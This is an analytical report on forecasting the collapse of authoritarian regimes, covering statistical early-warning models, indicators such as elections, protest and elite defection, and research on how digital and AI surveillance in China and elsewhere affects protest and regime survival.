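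The model sorted about 80 per cent of the countries correctly, both those heading for a crisis and those that stayed stable. In a harder test, it ranked every eligible country for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only information available two years earlier, and the top fifth were treated as warnings.

| Country-years, 1995–2004 | Crisis followed | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Warning (top fifth of risk) | 18 | 233 |
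| No warning | 3 | 992 |

The warnings covered 18 of the 21 crises, but only 18 of the 251 warnings, about 7 per cent, were right. Some of the others were early, since the paper estimates that almost half the countries entering the top tenth of risk had a crisis within five years.

The Task Force counts civil wars, mass killings and sharp moves towards autocracy as crises, but not peaceful transitions to democracy, so its crises differ from collapses. Its list includes an episode in China from 1988 to 1998, when the Party stayed in power throughout, but has no entry for East Germany in 1989.

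The model's accuracy has also declined. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that it peaked between 1995 and 2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used to test the model, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in supposedly safe autocracies, account for only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

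A model of nonviolent uprisings by two of the same scholars, Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder, had similar problems. *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (2015) compares explanations based on grievances, modernisation, the resources of the opposition and political opportunity. Political opportunity predicted uprisings best, but even a model that combined the strongest variables from all four gave mixed results for 2011 and 2012. The paper suggests paying more attention to what people choose to do. Kuran's theory supports this suggestion, because people in two countries with identical statistics can have very different thresholds for protest.

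### Forecasting month by month

Annual data miss a crisis that builds up in weeks. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) used monthly data on up to 168 countries to predict a narrower event, a leader gaining or losing power against the country's own rules. It counted 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014, mostly through coups and mass protests. Some were in democracies, and many left the regime in place.

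The forecast combines seven models, each on a theme such as protest, finance or conflict inside the government. Each model first estimates whether a country is at risk at all, usually from slow-changing facts such as its wealth. It then estimates how soon a change would come if the country is at risk, using faster-changing data such as monthly counts of news reports about protests and threats. Models received more weight if they had been accurate and added something the others lacked. The model of contagion from neighbouring countries received 68 per cent of the weight, the model of internal conflict 29 per cent, and the other five less than 1 per cent each.

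Given a month with a change and a month without one, the combined model assigned the higher risk to the month with the change about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For April to September 2014, its highest probabilities were 28 per cent for Ukraine, 19 for Bosnia and Herzegovina, 10 for Yemen, 7 for Egypt and 6 for Thailand. The team delivered the report on 8 May, and the Thai army seized power on 22 May.

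Predictive Heuristics' blog post *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) celebrated the modellers' own forecast, which had put Thailand fourth on the original list at about 9 per cent. A reader pointed out that they had also given a 91 per cent chance that nothing would happen. Andreas Beger replied that 9 per cent was 50 times the base rate, but he was comparing a six-month forecast with a one-month rate. The six-month base rate is about 1 per cent, so the forecast was about nine times as high, which is still useful information. The twenty highest probabilities in the later version of the list add up to about 1.2, so one hit among those twenty countries is roughly what the model implied.

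The model did worse on its next test, in Yemen, where Houthi rebels took the capital in September 2014 and the president resigned in January 2015. It ranked Yemen only 33rd for the first half of 2015, down from third in mid-2014. *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (Predictive Heuristics, 2015) traces the fall to the team's own changes. They had added data from the 1990s, revised the models, and replaced some suspicious estimates of how many Yemenis were excluded from power. Yemen ranked high only if they undid all three changes, so its earlier high ranking had depended partly on estimates that were probably wrong.

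Ward and Beger (2017) report in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* that their team issued new six-month forecasts every month during 2015, some with a delay of only five days.

### Why accurate models raise mostly false alarms

The 2014 forecasts show how misses trade off against false alarms. Beger and colleagues' data cover 25,748 country-months from 2001 to 2014, and the leader changed in 44 of them. The numbers of misses and false alarms depend on how high the estimated monthly risk must be before the analyst issues a warning.

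| Warn when monthly risk exceeds | Changes caught | Changes missed | False alarms | Warnings that were right | Calls that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43% | 22 | 22 | 2,199 | 1.0% | 91.4% |
| 1.6% | 4 | 40 | 77 | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| Never warn | 0 | 44 | 0 | None issued | 99.8% |

The model in the second row did better than the table suggests, because 38 of its 77 false alarms fell within six months of an actual change. If those count as correct, about half of its warnings were right, but it still missed 40 of the 44 changes.

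Tikuisis, Carment and Samy had the same problem when predicting conflict within 25 countries. Crises occurred in about 6 per cent of the half-month periods they studied. Their model's accuracy was usually more than 90 per cent, but it missed too many crises and raised too many false alarms to be reliable.

The arithmetic is general. Let *r* be the base rate, *h* the share of collapses that a model catches, and *f* the share of quiet years in which it raises a false alarm. The proportion of its warnings that are right is

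*rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Since 2001, regimes have collapsed at a rate of 3.8 per cent a year. At that rate, a model that was right about 80 per cent of collapses and 80 per cent of years without a collapse would catch 30 of the 38 collapses in 1,000 regime-years and raise 192 false alarms, so about one warning in seven would be right. For half its warnings to be right, it would have to catch just as many collapses while raising false alarms in about 3 per cent of years without a collapse, instead of 20 per cent. No model described here comes close to doing this.

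### Regime type and revolutionary origin

Regime type is the easiest indicator to observe, and it is informative, since military regimes fall several times as often as monarchies. In the Task Force model, though, full autocracy is one of the two safest categories, so the variable mostly identifies countries partway between dictatorship and democracy as at risk. For the Soviet Union, it would have been most useful for tracking change, because the contested elections of 1989 probably moved the country out of the full autocracy category two years before the Party fell.

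A forecaster can learn things from how a regime came to power that its current institutions don't show. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that autocracies born in violent social revolution last unusually long. Revolutionaries challenge the old order so radically that they provoke civil war or foreign attack. If they survive, the war leaves them with a united leadership and an army they built themselves, and it destroys the churches, landowners or old officer corps that might later have organised against them. The effect fades as the founding generation dies.

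This fits the cases fairly well. China, Cuba and the Islamic Republic of Iran all began in revolutions and have survived crises that forecasters thought would bring them down. The Soviet regime fell only long after its founders had died. The Soviet Union installed East Germany's rulers, while the Shah's dynasty, Egypt's officers and Syria's Baath Party owed their positions to coups. North Korea is harder to place, since its leaders had fought as guerrillas but took office under Soviet occupation.

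However, we remember the revolutionary regimes that lasted more readily than those that didn't. The Khmer Rouge governed Cambodia for less than four years before Vietnam invaded, and the Sandinistas in Nicaragua lost an election eleven years after their revolution. A regime's revolutionary origin is a good reason to start with a below-average estimate of its risk of collapse. But forecasters can't tell from its origin when that advantage has worn off, which is the main question in Iran, where veterans of the 1980s still hold senior posts.

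### Economic contraction

Carl Henrik Knutsen, Håvard Mokleiv Nygård and Tore Wig studied autocracies since 1946 in *Autocratic Elections* (2017) and found that growth averaged −0.13 per cent in years when a regime collapsed and 1.72 per cent in other years. The difference is smaller than many predictions of collapse assume, and some of it arises because the strikes and street fighting that accompany a collapse reduce output.

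A rough calculation shows how little a bad year should change a forecast. It assumes that growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of seven percentage points, a guess, in both collapse years and other years. A 5 per cent contraction is then about 1.25 times as likely in a collapse year as in another year. Such a contraction raises the yearly risk of collapse from 4.9 per cent to about 6 per cent, and a 10 per cent contraction raises it to about 7 per cent.

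Cáceres and Malone (2013), in *Forecasting leadership transitions around the world*, studied 162 countries and found that growth was very important for predicting changes in control of the executive the following year, while financial crises were not reliably useful. Their data include democracies, where voters can directly punish leaders for a recession. In the 2014 forecasts, high inflation shortened leaders' time in power and large foreign reserves lengthened it, but the financial model received only 0.6 per cent of the total weight.

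North Korea and Cuba survived far deeper slumps in the 1990s. The danger a slump poses to a ruler depends mainly on whether he can still pay his security forces, which Kim Jong Il could do but Assad barely could by 2024.

### Elections

Elections distinguish collapse years from other years far better than growth does. In the data of Knutsen and colleagues, 35 per cent of collapse years were election years, against 8 per cent of other years. If the average risk of collapse is 4.9 per cent a year, the risk is about 18 per cent in election years and 3.5 per cent in other years.

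Elections are linked to regime collapse partly because losing one is a way for a regime to end. Rulers who are already weak may also agree to elections they would otherwise have refused. Knutsen and colleagues tried to account for this and still found that elections raise the risk of collapse in the short run, because they give the opposition a date and a reason to act together. They found weaker evidence that elections help regimes survive in the longer run.

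A forecaster can use the figure without knowing which way causation runs, as long as the date is known in advance. Elections are the only trigger that is scheduled. But China, North Korea and Cuba hold no national election that the ruling party could lose, so the average fits them poorly, and the lower figure for years without elections may fit them better.

### A leader's death in office

Thirteen per cent of regimes whose leader died in office fell by the end of the following year. At the average rate of collapse, 5 to 10 per cent of all autocracies would fall over one to two years. A leader's death therefore raises the risk a little, but far less than the attention it attracts would suggest.

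Three Soviet general secretaries died in office between November 1982 and March 1985, and none of these deaths destabilized the regime. Gorbachev took power after the third. For a forecaster, who succeeds a leader matters more than the death itself, but it may take years to see what the successor will do. Few foreign observers in 1985 thought Gorbachev would dismantle the Party's powers.

### Protest and how regimes fall

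Protest is too common to be much of a warning by itself. Frantz and colleagues report that 60 per cent of dictatorships faced at least one protest of 50 people or more between 2000 and 2017, and that Iran and Zimbabwe faced one every year. Attempts at revolution are much rarer. *Revolutionary mass uprisings in authoritarian regimes* lists 79 in 165 autocracies since 1945.

Protest size helps predict whether a regime will fall, but not reliably. Chenoweth's rule of thumb is that governments rarely withstand a peaceful movement that draws 3.5 per cent of the population. If five million Iranians really did march on 9 January 2026, that was more than 5 per cent, yet the regime held. In Tunis in 2011, about 10,000 people, or 0.1 per cent of Tunisians, gathered on the main avenue, and the president fled that day. Scholars drew the rule from campaigns that sustained their numbers, whereas the Iranian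 crowds lasted two days before the shooting cleared them.

How fast a protest grows may be more informative than its total size. The crowd in Leipzig grew from 1,200 to 70,000 in five weeks, which showed that people who had stayed at home were changing their minds about the danger. Events abroad can also change people's minds, which may be why the contagion model received two-thirds of the weight in the 2014 forecasts.

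The way regimes fall has also changed. Frantz and colleagues find that coups ended about a third of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, while protests ended 16 per cent. From 2001 to 2017, coups accounted for 9 per cent of collapses and protests for 23 per cent, the same share as elections.

Those shares make protest look more powerful than it was. Before 2001, about 5 per cent of autocracies fell each year, so coups ended about 1.7 per cent of them a year and protests about 0.8 per cent. After 2001, 3.8 per cent fell each year, about 0.3 per cent to coups and 0.9 per cent to protests. The risk of falling to protest hardly changed, and protest's share grew mainly because successful coups became rare.

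The later figures rest on about four coups and nine protest movements, so a few more or fewer cases would change them. They also end in 2017. Soldiers have since seized power in Sudan, Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, though some of the governments they overthrew were elected. If the decline in coups has stopped, analysts will again have to forecast events that the organisers try to hide.

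### Defection by the elite and the army

Once a crisis has begun, whether the security forces obey is at least as good a guide to the outcome as any other indicator, as Egypt and Bahrain showed in 2011. But defection is hard to measure beforehand. One of the seven models of Beger and colleagues used news reports of officials publicly supporting one another, and leaders tended to survive longer when there were more such reports. But this model had less than 1 per cent of the weight in the final forecast, and officials in closed regimes like China's or North Korea's have to support one another in public.

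Early defections can also be a misleading sign of collapse. Some soldiers or police refused orders or deserted in China in 1989, in Syria in 2011 and 2012, and in Iran in January 2026. All three regimes survived these defections because they could replace those people or had enough others who obeyed. The regimes in Tunis, Moscow and Damascus fell when the leader could neither replace those who refused nor find enough others to obey.

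### Loss of a patron

Four of the twelve governments that lost Soviet support fell soon afterwards, but with so few cases that could be chance. If losing that support made no difference, four or more of the twelve would still have fallen about one time in six.

The kind of support a patron gave may matter more than the loss of that patron. Moscow's help to Cuba in the 1980s was mostly trade and oil, and Havana still had its own loyal army when the oil stopped. East Germany depended on the threat of Soviet tanks, and Syria on Russian aircraft and on Hezbollah and Iranian-led fighters. Both governments fell within weeks of being challenged, after their protectors declined to defend them. Material aid can be just as vital in a civil war. Afghanistan's communist government survived for three years after Soviet troops withdrew in 1989, but fell a few months after Moscow stopped sending weapons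 and fuel.

Analysts can often see this indicator in advance. Gorbachev's reluctance to use force was public by 1988, and Hezbollah's withdrawal from Syria was in the news in October 2024.

### The cases side by side

The table sorts the indicators by how they work. Slow conditions make a regime vulnerable for years, triggers start a crisis, and last-minute signs appear once the crisis is under way. Egypt counts as a fall, although many scholars see only a change of leader there.

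| Indicator | Regimes that fell | Regimes that survived | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow conditions** | | | |
| Stagnation or slump | Soviet Union, Syria 2024 | North Korea and Cuba in the 1990s, Iran 2026 | Years |
| No revolutionary origin | East Germany, Iran 1979, Tunisia, Egypt, Syria 2024 | Bahrain, Syria 2011 | Decades |
| Patron lost or unwilling | East Germany, Syria 2024 | North Korea, Cuba | Weeks to years |
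| **Triggers** | | | |
| Leader's death | None | China 1976, North Korea 1994 and 2011, Iran 2026 | Often none |
| Contested election | Soviet Union, Nicaragua 1990 | Iran 2009 | Months or more |
| Revolt in a similar country | East Germany, Egypt, Libya | Bahrain, Syria 2011, China after 1989 | Weeks to months |
| Mass protest | East Germany, Iran 1979, Tunisia, Egypt | China 1989, Bahrain, Syria 2011, Iran 2026 | Days to a year |
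| **Last-minute signs** | | | |
| Leaders hesitate to order force | East Germany, Iran 1979 | None | Days to months |
| Soldiers refuse or desert | Soviet Union, Tunisia, Egypt, Syria 2024 | China 1989, Syria 2012, Iran 2026, all on a smaller scale | Hours to days |

Analysts could see every slow-moving condition in advance, but each one was also present in regimes that survived. An economic slump is the least useful of them for distinguishing regimes that collapsed from those that survived. Revolutionary origin is more useful, though the Soviet Union collapsed despite having one and Bahrain's regime survived without one.

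Among the triggers, mass protest and revolts abroad appear about equally often in both columns. They are still worth watching, because most regimes in most years face neither, and a regime that does is in more danger than its slow conditions alone would suggest. This doesn't appear in the table because it leaves out the hundreds of years without such events.

In the cases here, leaders' hesitation to use force is the only sign that appeared in none of the regimes that survived. Only two regimes showed it, which is too few to prove a rule, and it is easy to misread, as American analysts did with the Shah in 1978.

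Once soldiers had stopped obeying, analysts had less than a day to revise a forecast in Tunisia, eleven days in Egypt and, counting from the fall of Aleppo, nine days in Syria. An analyst who reviewed each country once a quarter would have missed the change in all three.

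## Measured effects of digital and AI surveillance on protest and regime survival

About 5 per cent of autocracies collapsed each year before 2001, compared with 3.8 per cent a year from 2001 to 2017, while their use of digital repression grew. If digital repression caused that decline, analysts should lower the base rate further as surveillance improves. The evidence that digital repression reduces protest is fairly good, but the evidence that it keeps regimes in power is much weaker.

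### Measuring digital repression

Frantz and colleagues ran the main cross-national test. They used the Digital Society Project, in which country experts rate what each government does online, and combined six of its ratings into one index:

- censoring social media
- monitoring social media
- shutting down social media
- shutting down the internet
- filtering the internet
- running social media platforms that the state controls.

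The six ratings are closely correlated, so a single number summarises them well. A second index measures digital capacity, meaning what a government could do online if it chose to.

A country can score high without advanced technology. South Sudan averaged higher than China, because any government that controls the telephone companies can switch off the internet. None of the six items covers street cameras or facial recognition, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI surveillance.

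### Effects on protest and violence

Frantz and colleagues tested whether a regime faced fewer protests in the year after it tightened digital control, using a database of anti-government gatherings of at least 50 people. They compared each regime mainly with itself in other years. They lagged the index of digital control by a year because knowing the outcome could have influenced the experts' ratings. Experts who rated Tunisia in 2011, for example, knew that its government had fallen. The researchers adjusted for digital capacity, population, the leader's time in office, the years since the last protest, and the general rise in protest.

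| Outcome | Comparison | Typical level | Change with one more unit of digital repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any protest in the year | Same regime over time | 58% | 4 to 6 points lower |
| Amount of protest | Same regime over time | Varies | 6 to 10% lower |
| Torture and political killing | Same regime, year to year | Varies | Higher |
| Collapse | Between regimes | 3.7% | About 1.3 points lower |
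| Collapse | Same regime over time | 3.7% | Close to zero |

A one-unit tightening is large, slightly more than the standard deviation of 0.82, yet it still leaves the average dictatorship with a better than even chance of protest in a given year. The effect on whether any protest occurred weakened over the period, while the effect on the amount of protest grew.

Frantz and colleagues illustrate the result with Cambodia. After a fraudulent election in 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet, and passed a law that gave it power over telecommunications firms. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also violently attacked protesters, so it is unclear from this case how much of the decline came from the digital measures.

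Frantz and colleagues found that when a regime's digital repression rose, its use of torture and political killing rose too, even when they excluded years of civil war and collapse. This is evidence against the idea that digital repression replaces violence by preventing protests that the government would otherwise disperse. Their explanation is that police use online monitoring to identify whom to arrest. In Egypt, the authorities broke into dissidents' phones and used what they found to arrest at least 33 opposition figures.

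### Why the two survival estimates differ

The 1.3-point estimate compares the risk of collapse in regimes that use a lot of digital repression with the risk in regimes that use little, while the near-zero estimate measures how a regime's risk changed when its own use rose or fell.

Strong regimes may be better at both repression and survival. In the earlier example, half of all regimes have a yearly risk of 1.6 per cent and half a risk of 6 per cent. If the stronger half scored 0.8 higher on the index on average, a comparison between regimes would show a risk about 1.3 percentage points lower for each extra unit, even if digital repression had no effect. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for income, regime type and regime age, which should remove some of this bias but probably not all.

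Their list of average scores suggests the bias is real. Of the 20 regimes with the highest scores, 17 were still in power at the end of 2017, and 15 of those dated from 1993 or earlier, when almost none of their citizens had the internet. North Korea, ranked first, had survived a famine before social media censorship was possible. Tunisia's ruling party, ranked third, lost power to protesters in 2011. Sudan, Bangladesh and Syria were among the 17, but their rulers have since fallen.

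The within-regime estimate also has problems. A regime's score usually changes slowly, which leaves little variation to study. Rulers may also tighten control when they feel threatened, which would hide any protection they gained. Above all, there were only 41 collapses. By a rough calculation, chance alone would typically throw off an estimate from so few cases by about 0.7 points, and by more when it uses only changes within regimes. The study therefore can't rule out a real reduction of about one point.

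The 1.3-point estimate also depends on a flexible statistical method, and the result was not significant when Frantz and colleagues used two more conventional methods. They call the link between digital repression and durability small and statistically insignificant.

"The Digital Dictators", their essay for *Foreign Affairs* that year, suggests a stronger effect. Its evidence is a comparison between regimes and the fact that dictatorships now last longer, and both are consistent with technology having little effect. The within-regime test gives no support for the conclusion a reader could easily draw from the essay, that a dictator who buys more surveillance will last longer.

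### Fewer protests do not mean equally fewer collapses

The measured effect on protest is a reduction of 4 to 6 points out of 58, or 7 to 10 per cent. Regime collapses need not fall by as much, because regimes also lose power through elections, coups and insurgencies. Protest brought down about 0.9 per cent of autocracies a year between 2001 and 2017. If protests that topple governments became 7 to 10 per cent rarer, the yearly risk of collapse would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

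This is another reason to doubt the 1.3-point estimate. Even a regime that abolished protest would reduce its risk of collapse by only 0.9 points on average. To reduce it by 1.3 points, digital repression would also have to protect rulers from losing elections or from their own officers. That is possible, since protests preceded many of the elections that removed dictators, and governments can use the same tools to watch officials. Frantz and colleagues cite research suggesting that Chinese censors often leave posts about local corruption online so that the leadership can monitor local officials. But their index doesn't measure how closely a regime watches its generals.

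Digital tools may be least effective against the protests that matter most. A shutdown or an arrest can stop a march of 200 people, but identifying participants does little once tens of thousands are marching, as they were in Leipzig in 1989.

### Regimes were ageing before facial recognition

The typical dictatorship had governed for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for almost 25 years since 2000. Frantz and colleagues date the change to about the time new technologies began to spread, and argue that digital repression played a part.

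The lower collapse rate can't account for most of the increase. If 5 per cent of regimes fall each year, a regime lasts 20 years on average. At 3.8 per cent, it lasts about 26 years, which is about a third longer, but the reported figure more than doubled.

Much of the rest probably reflects when regimes began. After 1946, dozens of colonies became independent and many soon became dictatorships, so the average regime was young. Later, fewer new dictatorships formed and the surviving ones aged. In 2000, China's regime was 51 years old, Jordan's was 54 and Saudi Arabia's, by the same data, was 73.

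Facial recognition arrived too late to explain the rise in the average age of dictatorships. In China, which adopted it early and on a large scale, police purchases grew steadily from 2013. By then, the average age had already been much higher for more than a decade. Internet censorship fits the timing better, but there is little evidence that it lengthened regimes' lives either.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

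The most careful study of AI surveillance is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched reports of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with makers of facial-recognition software. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

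When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, local government purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, which suggests that officials were reacting to the unrest.

The effect of facial recognition on unrest is hard to measure because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects unrest but which police don't control. They gave an algorithm 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and wind speed, and data on whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day. The algorithm selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They then tested whether weather that favours unrest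 had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition.

| What the local government had bought | Rise in unrest, average stock | Rise in unrest, stock one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition for the police | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Facial recognition and cameras for the police | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Facial recognition for other public bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The table shows how much unrest rises, in standard deviations, when the weather becomes one standard deviation more favourable to it. Police facial recognition reduced this rise by a quarter, or by more than half when combined with high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce it. AI purchases by hospitals, schools and banks made no significant difference, which is evidence against the explanation that well-run cities both buy AI and have less unrest. The result also held after Beraja and colleagues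 controlled for past police hiring.

The main estimate of a quarter is only borderline statistically significant. Although the weather is random, police purchases of facial recognition are not, so an unmeasured difference between prefectures could explain the result. The technology also seems to have reduced spikes in unrest more than the average level. In ordinary weather, a larger stock of police facial recognition was associated with almost no reduction in unrest, although that comparison is vulnerable to the bias that using the weather was meant to avoid.

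All of this evidence concerns local unrest, much of which does not threaten the Party. Beraja and colleagues write in a footnote that they do not take their findings to show that AI is the main source of China's political stability, adding "yet" in brackets.

They also found that two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a software firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent. Such firms were about three times as likely to begin exporting. One regime's fear of protest may therefore make surveillance cheaper and better for other regimes.

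### Whom the police arrest and what the state stops paying for

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, examines how governments use information from surveillance. Dictators can prevent an uprising by arresting the committed opponents who would start it, or by spending money on services that keep everyone else content enough to stay at home. Arresting the right people is cheaper, but the police often don't know who they are because people hide their opinions. Xu focuses on the ruler's ignorance of citizens' views, while Kuran's theory of preference falsification is mainly about citizens' ignorance of one another's views.

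If digital surveillance lets rulers identify their opponents, governments that use it should make more targeted arrests and spend less on the public. Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a police system the Chinese government began funding in 2001. The first phase built population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance, and the second added street cameras. Counties completed the project at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had the system with changes over the same years in those that did not yet have it.

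After a county got the system, it spent more on public security and less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods, and the authorities arrested more political activists. These results held when Xu used several methods, including matching similar counties, to adjust for the possibility that officials installed the system first where they already planned a crackdown.

Xu did not measure whether the regime became safer. It may have, because the people who start protests were in jail, but a government that cuts services also gives ordinary citizens more reason to join any protest the police fail to stop.

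Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, study everyday obedience in China and argue that monitoring makes people follow rules more carefully, partly because they watch themselves and one another. The effect fades as people get used to the cameras and judge the risk of breaking a rule more realistically. If the same is true of protest, estimates from the first years after a surveillance system is installed will overstate its lasting effect.

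### Counting protests under censorship

China now has far more surveillance than it did in the years these studies cover, and its people still protest. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor, started in 2022, counts protests found in news reports, civil society reports and Chinese social media, partly by using machine learning.

| Period | Events recorded | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
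| All of 2025 | 5,343 | Up 44% |
| July to September 2025 | 1,392 | Up 45% |
| October to December 2025 | 1,363 | Up 8% |
| April to June 2026 | 846 | Down 45% |
| July to September 2026 | 948 | Down 33% |

The figures for 2025 come from two issues of Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025), one of which is the source for the third quarter. The latest figure comes from *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

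Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) attributes much of the 2026 fall in its protest count to censorship. On 12 February China's internet regulator ordered platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". From March to June, the monitor's staff found about half as many protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, as in the year before the order. If they were finding only half as large a share of protests as before, a 45 per cent fall in the count would mean that the actual number had risen by about 10 per cent. But fewer posts could also mean that there were fewer protests, perhaps because of repression. The timing of the order makes censorship the more likely explanation but does not prove it.

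The same problem affects the 44 per cent rise in 2025. A similar campaign at the start of 2024 reduced the number of protests the monitor could detect, so part of the rise may reflect an artificially low count in 2024. The project lost a source in 2025, when China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organisation that logged workers' protests, shut down. The project's researchers believe they record only a fraction of all protests, according to The Strategist.

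Censorship may also have affected the results on facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues took their unrest data from news reports and argued that censors had mostly left local unrest alone. But Freedom House found that two-thirds of a sample of 2,970 Douyin posts about protests in the second half of 2025 had disappeared. If police forces with better technology also keep more protests out of the news, some of the measured drop in unrest is a drop in reporting. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for types of event that differ in political sensitivity, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

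Even if the reported rise in protests is accurate, it would not contradict their study, because protests might have risen faster without the cameras. It also would not mean that the Party is in danger. Workers demanding unpaid wages led more than half of the protests in the last quarter of 2025, while homeowners led the largest share in the spring of 2026, often in disputes with property-management companies. Protesters usually target employers, developers and local officials, and the protests rarely spread to other cities.

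### Informants, neighbourhood officials and cameras

Minxin Pei, who had criticised attempts to date China's democratisation, argues in his book *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's surveillance relies mainly on people. The Communist Party has members in nearly every workplace, university and neighbourhood, and can order them to help the police. Officers keep lists of people to watch, such as petitioners and former prisoners, and visit them before sensitive dates. Pei estimates that about 1 per cent of the population serve as informants, close to the share of East Germans who collaborated with the Stasi. Most of this system existed before facial recognition, and by then the Party had already prevented a repeat of the 1989 national protests for two decades.

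*Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes the system Xi built as a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations. The Party still invests in the grassroots organisations. *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens*, which Kevin Slaten wrote for Freedom House in September 2026, describes new directives to strengthen community surveillance.

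Studies of facial recognition partly contradict Pei. Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This suggests that the software replaced some patrols, although people still had to act on what it found.

In June 2026, people in Chongqing gathered outside the home of a man whom activists accused of killing cats and dogs. The police detained some of them in public on the first day, and that brought more people out. The protest lasted four days, until the police cleared it by force. The surveillance cameras in Chongqing, one of China's largest cities, had not prevented it.

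Pei's argument also matters for other countries. Foreign governments that buy Chinese software don't get a party with around 100 million members to use it. If the software works mainly because of that organisation, estimates from China will overstate its effects elsewhere.

### What these data leave out about current AI

The cross-national data end in 2017 and the facial-recognition study ends in 2020, before language models could read and summarise millions of messages. Governments could already collect far more text and speech than their officers had time to review, and the new models remove much of that limit. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) gives two examples from September 2026. The AI company Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-linked intelligence operation had misused its models, and Hong Kong announced plans for an AI "City Brain". Neither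 example includes a measurement of its effect on dissent.

Studies of China can't measure the effect of AI on regime collapse, because the Party has not collapsed. Chinese cities differ in how much surveillance they have, but they have all had the same regime. Researchers will need to study other countries to measure AI's effect on collapse. In *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023) still described the effect of digitisation on dictatorships as empirically understudied.

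More years of data will only slowly improve estimates of how AI surveillance affects regime survival. If it cut the yearly risk of collapse from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, and half of all autocracies used it, a simple comparison would need about 5,000 regime-years from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With just over sixty autocracies in the world, collecting that much data would take about 160 years. Even if AI surveillance halved the risk, researchers would need nearly forty years of data.

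## Whether more capable AI would close off the ways regimes fall

Surveillance cameras and online censorship mainly protect a regime against protest, which is only one of the ways regimes fall. From 2001 to 2017, the average autocracy had about a 0.9 per cent chance each year of falling to protest, 0.9 per cent of losing power in an election, 0.3 per cent of falling to a coup, and 1.7 per cent of ending in other ways, including insurgencies and changes of the rules from within. More capable AI could lower some of these risks and raise others. Arguments about which risks would rise or fall are mostly theoretical, because the effects measured so far come from older and weaker technology.

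### Stopping an uprising before it starts

The phone that helps protesters find one another also helps the police find them. The political scientists Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a model with both effects. A government chooses how much effort, *r*, to put into preventive repression, meaning the surveillance, censorship and arrests that come before any mass protest. An opposition group chooses how much effort, *p*, to put into organising. *S*(*r*) is the chance that the government stifles the group at the start, and *G*(*p*) is the chance that a group which gets past that stage brings the government down. The regime falls with probability

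[1 − *S*(*r*)] × *G*(*p*)

Better technology makes it easier for a government to repress and for an opposition to organise. A government that expects more organising represses more, but an opposition that expects more repression organises less, because its work is more likely to fail. Better technology therefore always increases preventive repression, and with it the chance that an opposition is crushed early. The opposition's effort can go up or down, and so can the chance that the regime falls.

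A simple numerical version shows how wide the range is. Let *S* = *r* and *G* = *p*, and let effort reduce the government's payoff by *cr*²/2 and the opposition's by *kp*²/2. The best choices are then *r* = 1/(1 + *ck*) for the government and *p* = *c*/(1 + *ck*) for the opposition. When *c* and *k* are both 2, the regime has a 32 per cent chance of falling, the same as the ten-year base rate.

| What technology makes cheaper | Opposition stifled early | Surviving opposition wins | Regime falls |
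|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Repression, by half | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| Both, by half | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Repression by a quarter, organising by half | 40% | 60% | 36% |
| Organising, by half | 33% | 67% | 44% |

The outcome depends on whether AI helps rulers or their opponents more. Dragu and Lupu think rulers have an advantage, because some governments can ban tools that help only the opposition and keep those that help only the police, such as facial recognition. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives more weight to the opposition's gains, arguing that AI helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide.

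Dragu and Lupu use Egypt as their example in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* Mubarak's government was not very good at online surveillance and censorship. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government learned from that and invested heavily in both, and Egypt has had no protest movement on the scale of 2011 since. But Sisi's forces also killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo in August 2013, so it is hard to say how much of the lack of mass protest is due to technology.

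The model also treats the government as a single actor, with no soldiers who might refuse an order and no generals who might plot against it. It can therefore inform forecasts only about whether protest will bring down a regime.

### False alarms and missed threats

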